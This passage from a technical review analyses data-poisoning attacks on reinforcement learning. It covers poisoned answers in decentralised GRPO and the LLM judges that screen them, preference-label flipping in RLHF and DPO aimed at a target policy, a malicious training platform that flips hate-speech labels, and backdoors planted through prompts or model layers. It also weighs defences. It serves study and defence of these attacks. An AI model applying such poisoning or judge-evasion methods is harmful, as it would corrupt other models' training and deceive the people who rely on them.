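A stricter version would require participants to share the random seed they used to generate each answer. If computations gave exactly the same result on every machine, another participant could regenerate the answer and reject it if a single token differed. Blagoev and colleagues expect this to work but didn't build it.

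When participants have different models, an unlikely answer may simply come from another model. For this case, Blagoev and colleagues had a separate language model judge each answer. If the judge finds a mistake or irrelevant content, the answer's reward becomes zero. The table gives the errors of several judges on mathematics answers, where false alarms are rejections of good solutions from the GSM8K dataset.

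| Judge | Missed arithmetic attacks | Missed text attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | 1.5% | 3.8% | 25.3% |
| Qwen 14B, verdict without reasoning | 19.4% | 86.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.4% | 38.0% | 16.8% |
| Qwen 32B | 1.2% | 37.0% | 4.0% |

Making the 14B judge explain its criticism before giving a verdict cut the share of text attacks it missed from 86% to under 4%, but raised the share of good solutions it rejected from one in twenty to one in four. Blagoev and colleagues call this a slight increase, which seems to understate it. The largest judge had the fewest false alarms but often missed the irrelevant phrase. The researchers think larger models may focus on the mathematics and ignore unrelated text.

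During training, the 14B judge completely prevented the text and code attacks. The arithmetic attack succeeded until about iteration 50, after which the honest models unlearned it. Its early success is surprising because the judge missed only 1.5% of these answers, but GRPO's scaling may explain it. If an attacker sends a group of 12 poisoned answers and the judge's mistakes are independent, at least one gets through about 17% of the time. When exactly one does, it is the only answer in its group with a reward, so its advantage is 3.3, almost twice that of the right answer in the group of four above.

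The judge failed against the length attack because the long answers were correct and relevant. Blagoev and colleagues suggest setting a sensible maximum length for each task. According to Gensyn's summary, which seems to describe the first version of the paper, the judge did not work on code, but the published paper reports complete success. The method presumably changed between the versions.

A 14B judge is more than nine times the size of the model it protected, and it has to read every incoming answer. Using the model being trained as its own judge would take less compute, but this failed because the model wrote mostly gibberish at first and later approved everything. Training rewarded it for answers that earned full marks and never for correct verdicts, so it did not learn to reject poisoned answers. None of the four attacks was designed to evade a defence, and an attacker who knew about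 the judge could add text to mislead it.

Gensyn also proposes scoring individual parts of an answer, so that an unwanted phrase is penalised even if the rest is right. *DeepSeekMath* had already tested a method that scores each step of the reasoning. However, that method calculates a token's advantage by adding the scores for its own step and all later ones, so a bad phrase at the beginning could still have a positive advantage if enough good steps followed it. To prevent this, each score would have to apply only to the tokens it concerns, which Blagoev and colleagues consider impractical because it requires a model that already does the task well.

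### Learning from another participant's actions

As in policy induction on a DQN, the attacker supplies crafted training material and does not change the reward rule. But a DQN chooses its own actions, so the attacker has to influence each choice through a crafted input. In decentralised GRPO, the victim trains on actions that another participant chose, so the attacker can write the unwanted action directly into the answer.

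The true rewards worked against the attacker in Pong, but in GRPO they reinforce the unwanted content as long as it doesn't make the answer wrong. This limits what an attacker can teach. Adding a phrase or an unnecessary library doesn't lower the reward, but the arithmetic attack caused wrong answers, so the honest models would earn higher rewards by unlearning it.

Learning from another participant's actions is less risky when each action gets its own reward. A roadside unit can learn from an accurate record of another unit's mistake because the reward applies to that one decision. An answer in GRPO contains hundreds of actions and usually gets one reward, which may be unrelated to most of them.

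### A larger run with outside participants

Gensyn tested its system in a public demonstration with thousands of volunteers. Participants picked other people's answers at random, without any filtering, so a poisoned answer would have been as likely to be picked as an honest one. Amico and colleagues acknowledge that large groups can't assume trust and leave the filtering of answers to future work. No one has reported an attack on the demonstration. Blagoev and colleagues know of a few test deployments of decentralised reinforcement learning, but of none that pays its participants.

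*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a more guarded design, which the company Prime Intellect used to train a model with 32 billion parameters. Outside contributors generated the answers, but a trusted cluster did all the training. Contributors had to submit a compact record of the model's internal calculations with each answer. Trusted validators repeated the calculations for a random sample and compared the results. If a contributor's file failed this check, the system rejected the file, penalised the contributor and removed them from the run.

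These checks are mainly meant to catch contributors who save money by using a smaller model or stopping early. An attacker could write a poisoned answer by hand and run it through the correct model to produce a valid record. Jaghouar and colleagues also check whether the model would plausibly have chosen the answer's tokens, which should expose an answer written entirely by hand but might miss a short phrase inserted among thousands of ordinary tokens.

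The system assigned prompts with a fixed formula so that contributors couldn't pick easy ones. This would also hinder the arithmetic attack, which relies on choosing suitable questions. But contributors also reported the rewards for their own answers, and the validators only checked that these values were within set limits. As described, this check might let through a reward of 1 for a wrong answer, which would be closer to label flipping than to the attacks above.

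INTELLECT-2 also deducted 0.0003 from the reward for every token by which an answer missed its target length. Jaghouar and colleagues added this to let users control how long the model thinks, but it would also discourage needless length. A correct answer that was 1,000 tokens too long would earn 0.7 instead of 1. In a group with three correct answers of the target length, its advantage would be −1.73. If the other three answers were wrong and earned 0, its advantage would be +1.73, so the deduction discourages needless length only when the group contains better answers.

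### Other ways to share answers, and other ways in

Some newer methods are more selective about what a model learns from others. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) includes a method in which a learner uses another model's verified success only on prompts where it needs help, and otherwise trains on its own answers. This reduces its exposure to poisoned answers. But if those are the prompts on which all its own answers fail, it will have no clean successful answer to offset a poisoned one.

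*Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts for the differences between models that reuse one another's answers. An adjustment that gives less weight to answers the receiving model would rarely write could weaken the text attack, but it would also discard some of the new ideas that make sharing worthwhile.

Central training removes the exchange of answers between strangers, but an attacker can still poison the prompts. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls GRPO "essentially robust to preference data poisoning" when one trusted operator runs it, because no outside preference labels enter the process. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) instead planted a backdoor by poisoning only the prompts. The altered prompts led the model to solve tasks only when it also produced harmful content, so a verifier that checked the solution rewarded both. The attack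 had almost no effect on training performance.

Participants can also divide the model, with each one running a few of its layers. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Blagoev, te Lintelo and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who holds one of the middle sections and sees neither the prompts nor the finished text. The attacker prepares a backdoored copy of the model in advance and gradually adds the backdoor to its own section during training. The researchers tested the attack on supervised training and expect it to apply to reinforcement learning too. Screening the answers would not remove this attacker's access, because the attacker changes the model's parameters directly.

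## Flipped preference labels in language-model training

In decentralised GRPO, the attacker has to write poisoned answers, but when a language model learns from human comparisons, an attacker can do harm just by reversing people's choices between existing answers. In tests on language models, flipping 5% of these choices made the models' answers 25% to 163% longer on average. In a simplified mathematical model, an attacker can sometimes choose flips that teach a particular policy.

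### Two ways to learn from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a pool of comparisons, usually from many annotators. An annotator sees a prompt $x$ and two answers, and picks the better one. The dataset records a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. In offline RLHF, developers collect all the comparisons before training begins.

A comparison contains no numerical reward, so developers usually assume that each answer has a hidden reward $r$ and that annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model:

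$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the rewards are equal, the annotator has a 50% chance of choosing each answer. A gap of 2 raises the chance of choosing the better answer to 88%. Developers can train a reward model to make the recorded choices as likely as possible under this formula. They then train the language model to earn high rewards from it, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model $\pi_{ref}$, usually the language model as it was before this stage.

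Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It relies on the fact that the best policy π for any reward, given that penalty, satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. The loss for one comparison is therefore

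$$\ell = -\log \sigma(h), \qquad h = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The quantity $h$ measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. With either method, the label determines which answer training reinforces.

### What one swapped pair does to the gradient

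Let $u = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, the direction in which the parameters must move to favour the preferred answer. The gradient of the loss is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-h)\,u \quad\text{with the correct label,} \qquad +\beta\,\sigma(h)\,u \quad\text{after a swap.}$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the correct label makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other answer, and the swapped label does the opposite. The swap changes the gradient by exactly $\beta u$ because σ(h) and σ(−h) add up to 1.

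A false label pushes hardest when it contradicts something the model has already learned. With β = 1, the correct and swapped labels both push with a factor of 0.5 at the start of training, when $h = 0$. Once the model has learned the pair well enough to reach $h = 2$, the correct label pushes with a factor of only 0.12, but a swapped one would push the wrong way with a factor of 0.88.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, apply this to log-linear policies, which give each answer a score from a weighted sum of fixed features:

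$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\psi(x,y)^\top \theta\big)$$

For these policies, $u$ is the difference between the two answers' features, $\psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l)$. It doesn't depend on θ, so flipping pair $i$ adds the same vector $v_i = \beta u_i$ to the gradient throughout training. The attacker can calculate every $v_i$ in advance.

### Choosing flips that add up to a target

Suppose the attacker wants training to end at parameters θ†. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the unpoisoned loss at that point. Training settles where the gradient is zero, so the attack succeeds exactly if the flipped pairs $F$ satisfy

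$$\sum_{i \in F} v_i = -g^\dagger$$

The attacker tries to find the smallest such set. For example, a model might have two features and a required sum of (0.6, 0.2).

| Pair | Effect of flipping it |
|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.1) |
| B | (0.1, 0.1) |
| C | (0.4, −0.3) |
| D | (0.1, 0.3) |
| E | (0.1, 0.2) |

Flipping A and B works, and so does flipping C, D and E. Both sets produce exactly the same policy, but the first takes one fewer flip. Flipping A alone leaves a residual of (0.1, 0.1), with length 0.14.

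The attack succeeds approximately if the length of the residual is at most a tolerance ε:

$$\Big\|\sum_{i \in F} v_i + g^\dagger\Big\| \le \varepsilon$$

The learned parameters are then within $\varepsilon/m$ of $\theta^\dagger$, where $m$ is a lower bound on the curvature of the loss. With $k$ features, the learned policy is within $\rho$ of the target policy if $\varepsilon \le m\rho/(2\sqrt{k})$.

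These results assume that the attacker knows the features and the dataset, that no feature vector is longer than 1, and that the victim trains until the loss reaches its minimum. Yang and colleagues also add a penalty for moving away from the reference parameters, which ensures that there is only one minimum.

The shift is not constant in a neural network, because $u$ changes as the network learns. An attacker could still choose flips that make the gradient zero at θ†, but training might converge to other parameters. For a separately trained reward model, the shift is constant if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, but the effect on the final policy also depends on the reinforcement learning that follows.

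### When no set of flips is enough

Each flip changes the gradient by at most 2β, so an exact attack needs at least $\|g^\dagger\|/(2\beta)$ flips and an approximate one at least $(\|g^\dagger\| - \varepsilon)/(2\beta)$.

A stricter limit takes direction into account. Let $B$ be the length of the largest $v_i$, and let μ, the coherence, be the greatest similarity in direction between any two of them, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for parallel. No attack with $K$ flips can meet the tolerance if

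$$\|g^\dagger\| - \varepsilon > B\sqrt{K + \mu K(K-1)}$$

With ten flips and $B = 1$, the limit on the right-hand side is 3.2 when μ = 0 and 10 when μ = 1. Yang and colleagues measured a coherence μ of 0.807 in a random selection of real comparisons, which gives a limit of 9.1. In a selection they had made more varied, the coherence was 0.263 and the limit was 5.8. They also prove a second limit, $\sqrt{K}\,\|V\|$, where $\|V\|$ is the spectral norm of the matrix whose columns are the vectors $v_i$.

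A target within these limits may still be out of reach, because the available flips may not point in the right directions. Determining whether a target is reachable is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. The limits also concern the residual, and a small residual is sufficient but not necessary for a similar policy, so a policy slightly outside the tolerance could still be close enough for the attacker's purposes.

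### Recovering a known set of flips

Yang and colleagues tested two search methods on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. BAL-A searches for a small set of flips that leaves little residual, but it is too slow for large datasets. BMP-A picks one flip at a time. It takes the unused pair whose $v_i$ best matches the direction of the remaining residual, subtracts that vector, and repeats until it runs out of flips or meets the tolerance.

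Each target was the sum of the effects of flipping randomly chosen labels, so a solution always existed, and the experiments tested whether the methods could find it. When the target came from flipping the labels of seven out of 50 pairs, both methods found all seven, BAL-A in 0.69 seconds and BMP-A in 0.00014 seconds.

When ten of the 401 pairs were flipped, BMP-A found more of the flips in the varied selection than in the random one. In the random selection, its wrong choices sometimes increased the residual. BMP-A's rule, as printed, ignores whether a vector points towards the target or directly away from it, which may explain some of the wrong choices. The proof that BMP-A picks correctly covers at most two flips in the varied selection and one in the random selection.

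In the 50-pair test, the flips moved the learned policy 0.224 away from the policy trained on clean labels. Yang and colleagues compare this with the distance between the attacked and target policies, which was about 0.012. That small distance isn't strong evidence of a successful attack, because it changed only slightly in runs where BAL-A missed many of the flips. Yang and colleagues attribute the slight change to the small dataset.

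The target was also the result of seven random flips, so 0.224 is the effect of random flipping. The experiments show that an attacker can find the flips that produce a reachable policy, but not how often a policy that an attacker would want is reachable.

### A training platform that flips labels on one topic

An individual annotator is unlikely to have access to the whole dataset and the model's features, but a company that trains models for customers does. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, studied an attack by such a platform. It chooses flips by topic, which requires no knowledge of gradients:

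1. A classifier checks the customer's comparisons for hate speech about gender, race, origin, sexuality, religion or age.
2. The platform picks some or all of the matching comparisons at random and swaps their preferred and rejected answers.
3. It trains a reward model on the whole altered dataset.
4. It uses that reward model to train the customer's language model with PPO.

Customers whose data doesn't concern the topic get honest training, which makes the platform harder to catch.

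The experiments used 6,192 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants. The classifier had marked a quarter of them (1,548) as related to hate speech. The table shows the accuracy of two small reward models on clean test comparisons covering all topics.

| Share of hate-speech labels flipped | Share of all labels | DistilBERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
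| None | 0% | 65.74% | 66.65% |
| 25% | 6.25% | 63.66% | 65.61% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 62.67% | 66.00% |
| 75% | 18.75% | 59.90% | 63.01% |
| 100% | 25% | 59.08% | 63.36% |

Suppose honest annotators within the topic choose the harmless answer 90% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model would learn a reward gap of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, in favour of harmless answers. Flipping a random quarter of the labels lowers the share that favour harmless answers to 70% and the gap to 0.85. Flipping half removes the gap, and flipping three quarters makes it −0.85, so the reward model favours hateful answers. Accuracy should therefore drop most between 50% and 75%. Both models show their largest drop there, but with only one figure per setting, this could be a coincidence.

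The gap also shrinks by more than half when only a quarter of the topic's labels are false. Entezami and Naseh trained three sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 762 million parameters, and scored the models' responses with a clean reward model. They report that flipping a quarter of the hate-speech labels changed the scores significantly, which the smaller gap may explain. Flipping all of them generally lowered the scores, but the pattern varied between models, and the paper presents the results only as graphs.

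The clean reward model picks the right answer only about two thirds of the time, so it is a weak judge. Entezami and Naseh acknowledge that human evaluation would be more reliable. They also didn't flip the same number of labels at random across all topics, so the experiment doesn't show how much the attacker gains by selecting a topic.

They tested no defence, but customers could withhold some comparisons from the platform and use them to test the reward model they receive. These labels would be clean because the platform never had them. Checking accuracy by topic would help, since a reversal on one topic may barely change overall accuracy.

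### Chosen flips as a form of policy induction

An attack can be both label flipping, which refers to what the attacker alters, and policy induction, which refers to what the attacker gets the learner to do. If flipped labels make a model learn the policy at θ†, the attacker has induced a policy without altering any observations. Neither the roadside label flipper, who picked vehicles at random, nor Han and colleagues' reward-reversing attacker had a target policy.

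Random flips, like random reward reversals, mostly weaken the training signal, and their other effects largely cancel out. For example, 100 vectors of length 1 with unrelated directions add up to a vector of length only about 10. An attacker could match that length with 10 vectors that point the same way.

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) use this redundancy in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* to reduce the number of flips an attack needs. Their method takes the flips from any existing attack and searches for a smaller set with the same sum, just as A and B could replace C, D and E in the earlier example.

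In one test on artificial data, the researchers gave each label a 10% chance of being flipped, then replaced those random flips with a set chosen to use fewer flips. When the dataset was large enough, the two sets' effects on predicted preferences differed by only about a tenth of the random flips' effect. The method began to save flips once there were roughly five times as many comparisons as features.

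They also tested it on language models trained with DPO, starting from an earlier attack called RLHFPoison. This attack flips 5% of the labels to make a model write longer answers without otherwise changing its behaviour. The next table shows how much longer the answers were than those of a model trained on the original labels.

| Dataset and model | Longer with 5% flipped | Reduction in flips | Longer after the reduction |
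|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 44% | 13.4% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2 7B | 29% | 10.6% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2 13B | 25% | 8.2% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 55% | 30.4% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2 7B | 108% | 29.8% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2 13B | 163% | 20.0% | 127% |

The original attack had a large effect with only a few chosen flips, whereas randomly reversing up to 20% of test results barely affected a coding model in Plesner and colleagues' experiments. The two experiments measured different things, and there is no particular reason to expect random flips to make answers longer. A fair comparison would flip 5% of the same preference labels at random and measure length again.

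The benefit of the smaller sets is less clear. For Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, the method removed 30% of the flips but lost half of the effect. Leaving out some of the original flips might have worked as well. The theory assumes fixed features, whereas these experiments trained the whole language model, which could explain why the effect wasn't preserved.

### Removing the pairs that could do the most harm

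Kusaka and colleagues write that earlier studies of label flipping in RLHF found that existing defences were of limited use. Their own theory suggests that models with more features are harder to attack, because fewer sets of flips have the same effect.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose a defence based on the length of $v_i$. A flip reverses the vector's direction but leaves its length unchanged, so the defender can measure how much harm each pair could do without knowing which labels are false. Trim-K removes the $K$ pairs with the longest vectors, where $K$ is the largest number of flips the defender expects. If $N$ is the total number of pairs and δ is the greatest length among those that remain, any surviving flips can shift the average gradient by at most

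$$\frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

The defence also discards many honest comparisons, which introduces an error of its own. Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives the most influential ones less weight.

They tested the defences on 160,000 comparisons with 30% of the labels flipped, which they describe as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. The scores below measure how much the learned policy differs from one trained on clean labels, with 0 meaning no difference. In the second row, all three methods add a penalty for moving away from the reference parameters.

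| Attack | No trimming | Trim-K | Soft-Trim-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips the most influential pairs | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| Flips pairs to reach a target policy (BMP-A) | 0.1296 | 0.1176 | 0.1232 |

The first attack presumably flips the very pairs that Trim-K removes, which would make it the easiest possible case for the defence. The remaining 0.018 would then come from losing 30% of the data. BMP-A chooses pairs by direction instead of length, and Trim-K reduces its damage by only 9%.

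The defender also has to guess $K$. The guarantee fails if the guess is too low, and more honest data is discarded if it is too high. On three datasets, the versions with the extra penalty did better than ordinary DPO when 20% to 30% of the labels were false. With fewer flips, the defence could reduce performance more than the attack would. RLHFPoison flipped only 5% of the labels, so a defender facing an attack of that size might do better without trimming.

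## Why policy induction tends to do more damage

Label flipping did less harm than policy induction on the roadside units, but it isn't always a weak attack. Flipping 5% of preference labels more than doubled the length of some language models' answers. Sedar and colleagues attribute the difference on the roadside units to the crafted inputs, which the attacker injects at every training step to serve a chosen goal. This explanation combines two possible causes, the aim of the changes and their number. Errors may also spread through the DQN's own value estimates, and the attacker was still deceiving the unit when Sedar and colleagues measured its reward. The number of changes and how they measured the damage probably explain much of the gap, but no experiment has separated these causes.

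### Random flips rarely change the best decision

Suppose an attacker relabels a fraction ζ of a group of malicious messages that the unit can't tell apart. On average, flagging one of these messages earns more immediate reward than accepting it by

$$(1-\zeta)(a+d) - \zeta(b+c)$$

The table shows this advantage for the illustrative rewards $a = d = 2$ and $b = c = 1$.

| Share of the group relabelled | Advantage of flagging |
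|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 |
| 5% | 3.7 |
| 20% | 2.8 |
| 50% | 1.0 |
| 66.7% | 0 |
| 100% | −2.0 |

At the 5% share used in the roadside study, flagging keeps more than 90% of its advantage. The best decision doesn't change until the share reaches two thirds.

Huang and Zhu (2020), in *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning*, study the same question for ordinary Q-learning, with costs in place of rewards. They show that the learner converges when the falsification is bounded, and that the attacker cannot induce the target policy with false costs in a certain range. Their analysis assumes a finite number of states, so these results aren't guaranteed to hold for a neural network.

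The calculation above also assumes that the unit sees enough examples to average out the false labels, and that its decision doesn't affect later rewards. Small samples could break the first assumption, because the attacker relabels whole vehicles. If only one vehicle behaves in a particular way, there is a 5% chance that every example of that behaviour has a false label. If two vehicles share the behaviour, that chance falls to about 0.25%. With 20 similar vehicles, the advantage would typically vary by only about 0.3 around its average of 3.7, so random flips should rarely reverse the decision for a common kind of misbehaviour.

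Memorising individual vehicles could also do harm. Sedar and colleagues selected six fields from each message as features, including a timestamp and the vehicle's pseudonym. If these reach the network, it could learn to recognise a relabelled vehicle and accept everything that vehicle sends. For that vehicle, ζ would be 1. The mistake might not extend to other vehicles, though. A vehicle in a Sybil attack would also be hard to memorise, because it changes its pseudonym with every message.

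### Crafted changes with a common aim

Random flips conflict with the correct labels on similar messages, whereas each crafted change in policy induction pushes the unit towards the action that π_adv would take. The true rewards still work against the attack, but they can't correct the unit if malicious messages look genuine and genuine ones look malicious.

Suppose a fraction $q$ of messages are malicious, and the attacker makes a fraction $f$ of each class look like the other. Of all messages, $q(1-f)$ are malicious and look it, while $(1-q)f$ are genuine but look malicious. Flagging the ones that look malicious is the better choice only if

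$$q(1-f)(a+d) > (1-q)f(b+c)$$

With $q$ = 0.3 and the same rewards as before, this stops being true when $f$ exceeds about 46%. An attacker who alters every message could conceivably reach that level, whereas a label flipper limited to 5% is far below the threshold of two thirds. But small changes to the few numbers in each message may not disguise half the traffic.

Sedar and colleagues write that policy induction makes the unit accept malicious messages and raise more false alarms. Which error is more common depends partly on the rewards. A unit that can't tell malicious messages from genuine ones would flag every message under the rewards in the group's earlier paper, but under the rewards used here it would do best to accept every message.

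An attacker who alters observed states can also exploit a neural network's vulnerability to adversarial examples, which, as Xu and colleagues point out, an attacker who only falsifies rewards can't do. Both kinds of attacker can exploit the fact that a learner may settle on a bad policy because it hasn't tried the alternatives often enough.

### The two attackers had very different budgets

If all vehicles send messages at the same rate, the label flipper in the roadside study tampers with 1.5% of records. The policy inducer tampers with all of them, or about 67 times as many. Policy induction could therefore do more total damage even if each of its changes is less harmful.

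Some experiments on other tasks have corrupted the same share of records for each type of data. *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) studied agents that learn from stored records without acting during training. It added random noise to the states, actions, rewards or next states in 30% of the records. On the simulated robot Hopper, two leading methods, EDAC and MSG, were particularly vulnerable to false states and false next states. A third method, IQL, withstood false states, actions and rewards fairly well but performed poorly with false next states.

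These results suggest that unequal coverage isn't the only reason tampering with observations does more harm. Because the changes were random, the results also show that tampering with states can do considerable damage even without a chosen goal. However, these agents learned to control robots, and their next states contain much more information about future rewards than a roadside unit's do.

Attacks that alter the same share of records can also differ in how much they change each record. *ADG* (2025) multiplies the range of its random false rewards by 30 because agents that learn from stored data tend to withstand small reward errors. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) measures total corruption by multiplying the number of altered records by the size of the change. In one of its settings, next-state changes of size 2.0 in 20% of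 records give a total of 400,000, while in another, changes of size 1.2 in 30% of records give a smaller total of 360,000.

A one-unit change in a reward isn't comparable with a one-unit change in a vehicle's speed. Under the theoretical analysis by Yang and colleagues, false rewards and false next states can be compared by how far they can move the expected training target. With the illustrative rewards, a flipped label changes the reward by 3, whichever action the unit takes. If 1.5% of records are relabelled, the average change across all records is 0.045. A policy inducer who alters every next state would match this by moving each discounted next-state value by only 0.045. This comparison leaves out the altered message's effect on the unit's current decision, so it probably understates the policy inducer's budget.

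### How a false value spreads to earlier states

Suppose a crafted change alters the target network's highest estimate for the next state by Δ. The DQN's training target then changes by γΔ, and the error spreads as follows:

1. Training moves the estimate for the current state and action towards the false target.
2. The learner copies its parameters to the target network, which now gives a false value for the current state.
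3. When the learner trains on a record of the step before, that false value enters its target, again multiplied by γ.

In a chain where each state has only one possible next state, an error that has fully propagated back $k$ steps has size $\gamma^k\Delta$. With the roadside study's γ of 0.995, about 61% of the error remains after 100 steps, and it takes 138 steps to fall by half. With γ = 0.9, it falls by half in about seven steps. In real traffic, many different messages can follow a given state, so clean records dilute the error. But the network uses the same parameters for many states, so an error can also spread immediately to states that resemble the affected one.

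False rewards spread in the same way. If every reward is wrong by ε, the resulting error $e$ in the value satisfies

$$e = \varepsilon + \gamma e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.995, the error grows to 200ε. It also grows to 200ε if false next states change every target by ε. The discount factor amplifies both kinds of error equally, so it can't by itself explain why policy induction does more harm.

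A large accumulated error doesn't necessarily change a decision either. For a unit that judges every message correctly, the relabelled messages reduce the average reward by 0.045, which adds up to a loss of 9 from a total value of about 260. But because the unit's decision barely affects what comes next, the estimates for flagging and accepting fall by about the same amount.

A more relevant difference is how wrong a single training target can be. A flipped label changes it by 3. A false next state can change it by as much as the network's estimates vary, and if no reward is larger than $R_{max}$, the true values can be as large as

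$$\frac{R_{max}}{1-\gamma}$$

With a maximum reward of 2 and γ = 0.995, this is 400. Values in ordinary traffic probably vary much less, but a network may give strange estimates for inputs unlike those it was trained on.

Yang and colleagues found such outliers when they examined 2,048 training targets after training IQL for three million steps. False rewards had little effect on the distribution of the targets, while false next states made extreme values much more common. Performance was generally lower when there were more extreme values.

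They then replaced the squared loss with the Huber loss, which is

$$\ell(x) = \begin{cases} x^2/(2h) & \text{if } |x| \le h \\ |x| - h/2 & \text{if } |x| > h \end{cases}$$

where $x$ is the error and $h$ is a threshold. Under the squared loss, a target that is wrong by 100 pulls the network 100 times as hard as one that is wrong by 1. Under the Huber loss, the pull stops growing once the error exceeds $h$. The change made IQL much more robust to false next states, which is good evidence that extreme targets caused some of the damage.

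Extreme targets could also slow a roadside unit's learning, even though they affect both actions alike on average. If the false next-state values varied with a standard deviation of 40, the unit would need about 800 records of each action in similar states to estimate an advantage of 4 with a typical error of 2. The actual variation could be much smaller, and Sedar and colleagues don't report it.

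### Reward measured while the attack continues

A policy inducer can reduce the reward both by teaching the unit a bad policy and by deceiving it each time it makes a decision. Separating the two effects requires testing the unit on both clean and altered inputs.

| | Tested on clean inputs | Tested on altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without an attack | Normal performance | Effect of momentary deception |
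| Trained under attack | Effect of learned damage | Both effects together |

The reward curves for the policy-induced source units belong in the bottom right cell. Suppose the normal reward is 1.3 per message. A clean-trained unit falls to 0.4 on altered inputs, while a unit trained under attack earns 0.2 on altered inputs and 1.1 on clean ones. The training curve would show a loss of 1.1, but the lasting loss, measured on clean inputs, would be only 0.2.

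A unit can also earn a high reward during an attack without having learned a good policy. If an attacker consistently made every malicious message look genuine and every genuine one look malicious, the unit could learn to interpret appearances in reverse. It would then earn the full 1.3 while the attack continued, but when the attack stopped, it would get every message wrong and average −1.3. An attacker who kept adapting the changes in response to the unit would probably prevent it from learning this reversal.

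The recovery study by Behzadan and Munir tested attacked agents on clean frames and found lasting damage from the heaviest attacks. They argue that wrong behavior learned under attack can persist because the network's learned features may not distinguish an altered state from the original. This doesn't quite fit how the attack works, since the change fools the network only if the network responds differently to the two states. Perhaps the behavior partly carries over because the network processes both states with the same parameters.

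False rewards don't change the inputs, so the learned policy is simpler to test. Xu and colleagues tested theirs after each training epoch and kept the best result. This measures a policy the agent actually learned, but it could miss damage that appeared later. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) measures a robot's ordinary performance separately from the success of an attack that makes the robot misbehave when a printed pattern appears in its camera view.

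The roadside study came close to a clean test, because the receiving unit tried out each source's policy on its own traffic. If that traffic was unaltered, the rewards from these trials would reflect some of the learned damage, though differences between the units' traffic would also affect the rewards. Sedar and colleagues don't publish them.

### A few chosen changes can do more than many random ones

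Xu and colleagues explain why poisoning rewards at random times is a weak attack. If an attacker changes the reward by Δ with probability κ, every action's average reward changes by κΔ. When all episodes have the same length, this does not change the ranking of policies. An effective attack has to make a bad policy look like the best one. It should also leave the rewards for that policy's actions unchanged, so that it uses little of its budget once the agent has learned the policy.

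Xu and colleagues' action-inducing attack generates a random policy and penalises the agent whenever its action differs from that policy's choice. They compared it with a randomly timed attack and with the action-evasion attack, which penalises selected actions. All three had the same limits on the size of each change, the total change per episode and the share of training steps affected, which ranged from 0.5% to 20%. The randomly timed attack was the least effective in most cases, but the other two also failed sometimes, for example against a DQN variant learning LunarLander.

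The same principle could make label flipping more dangerous for a roadside unit. Suppose the attacker still relabels only 5% of misbehaving vehicles, but picks vehicles that all use one recognisable kind of false message. If that kind makes up a share $g$ of misbehaving vehicles, the attacker can relabel a fraction $0.05/g$ of it. With the illustrative rewards, accepting these messages becomes the better choice when

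$$\frac{0.05}{g} > \frac{2}{3}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad g < 7.5\%$$

The attacker could therefore teach the unit to accept any recognisable kind of misbehaviour used by fewer than 7.5% of misbehaving vehicles. If 7% used it, missing them all would reduce the unit's average reward by 0.084, or about 6%. On a reward curve this would look like a mild attack, even though the unit would detect none of those vehicles.

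Carefully chosen preference flips can also steer a language model towards a particular policy. In the federated pilot by Zheng and Chen, interfering only in states where the policy was uncertain did more damage than interfering in every state. So the amount of tampering is a poor guide to the harm when one attacker chooses carefully what to tamper with and the other doesn't. The roadside study compares random flips with crafted inputs, so it can't show whether policy induction would still do more damage than well-chosen flips.

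### A fair comparison

A fair experiment would test random and chosen versions of both attacks on the same detector.

| | Random | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Flip labels picked at random | Flip the labels that do most to promote π_adv |
| Observations | Add random noise at random steps | Add crafted changes at the steps where they do most to promote π_adv |

The two chosen attacks should have the same target policy, such as accepting one particular kind of false message, and should start with the same knowledge of the victim. If π_adv also flags genuine messages, the label flipper must be able to change labels in both directions, unlike the one in the roadside study.

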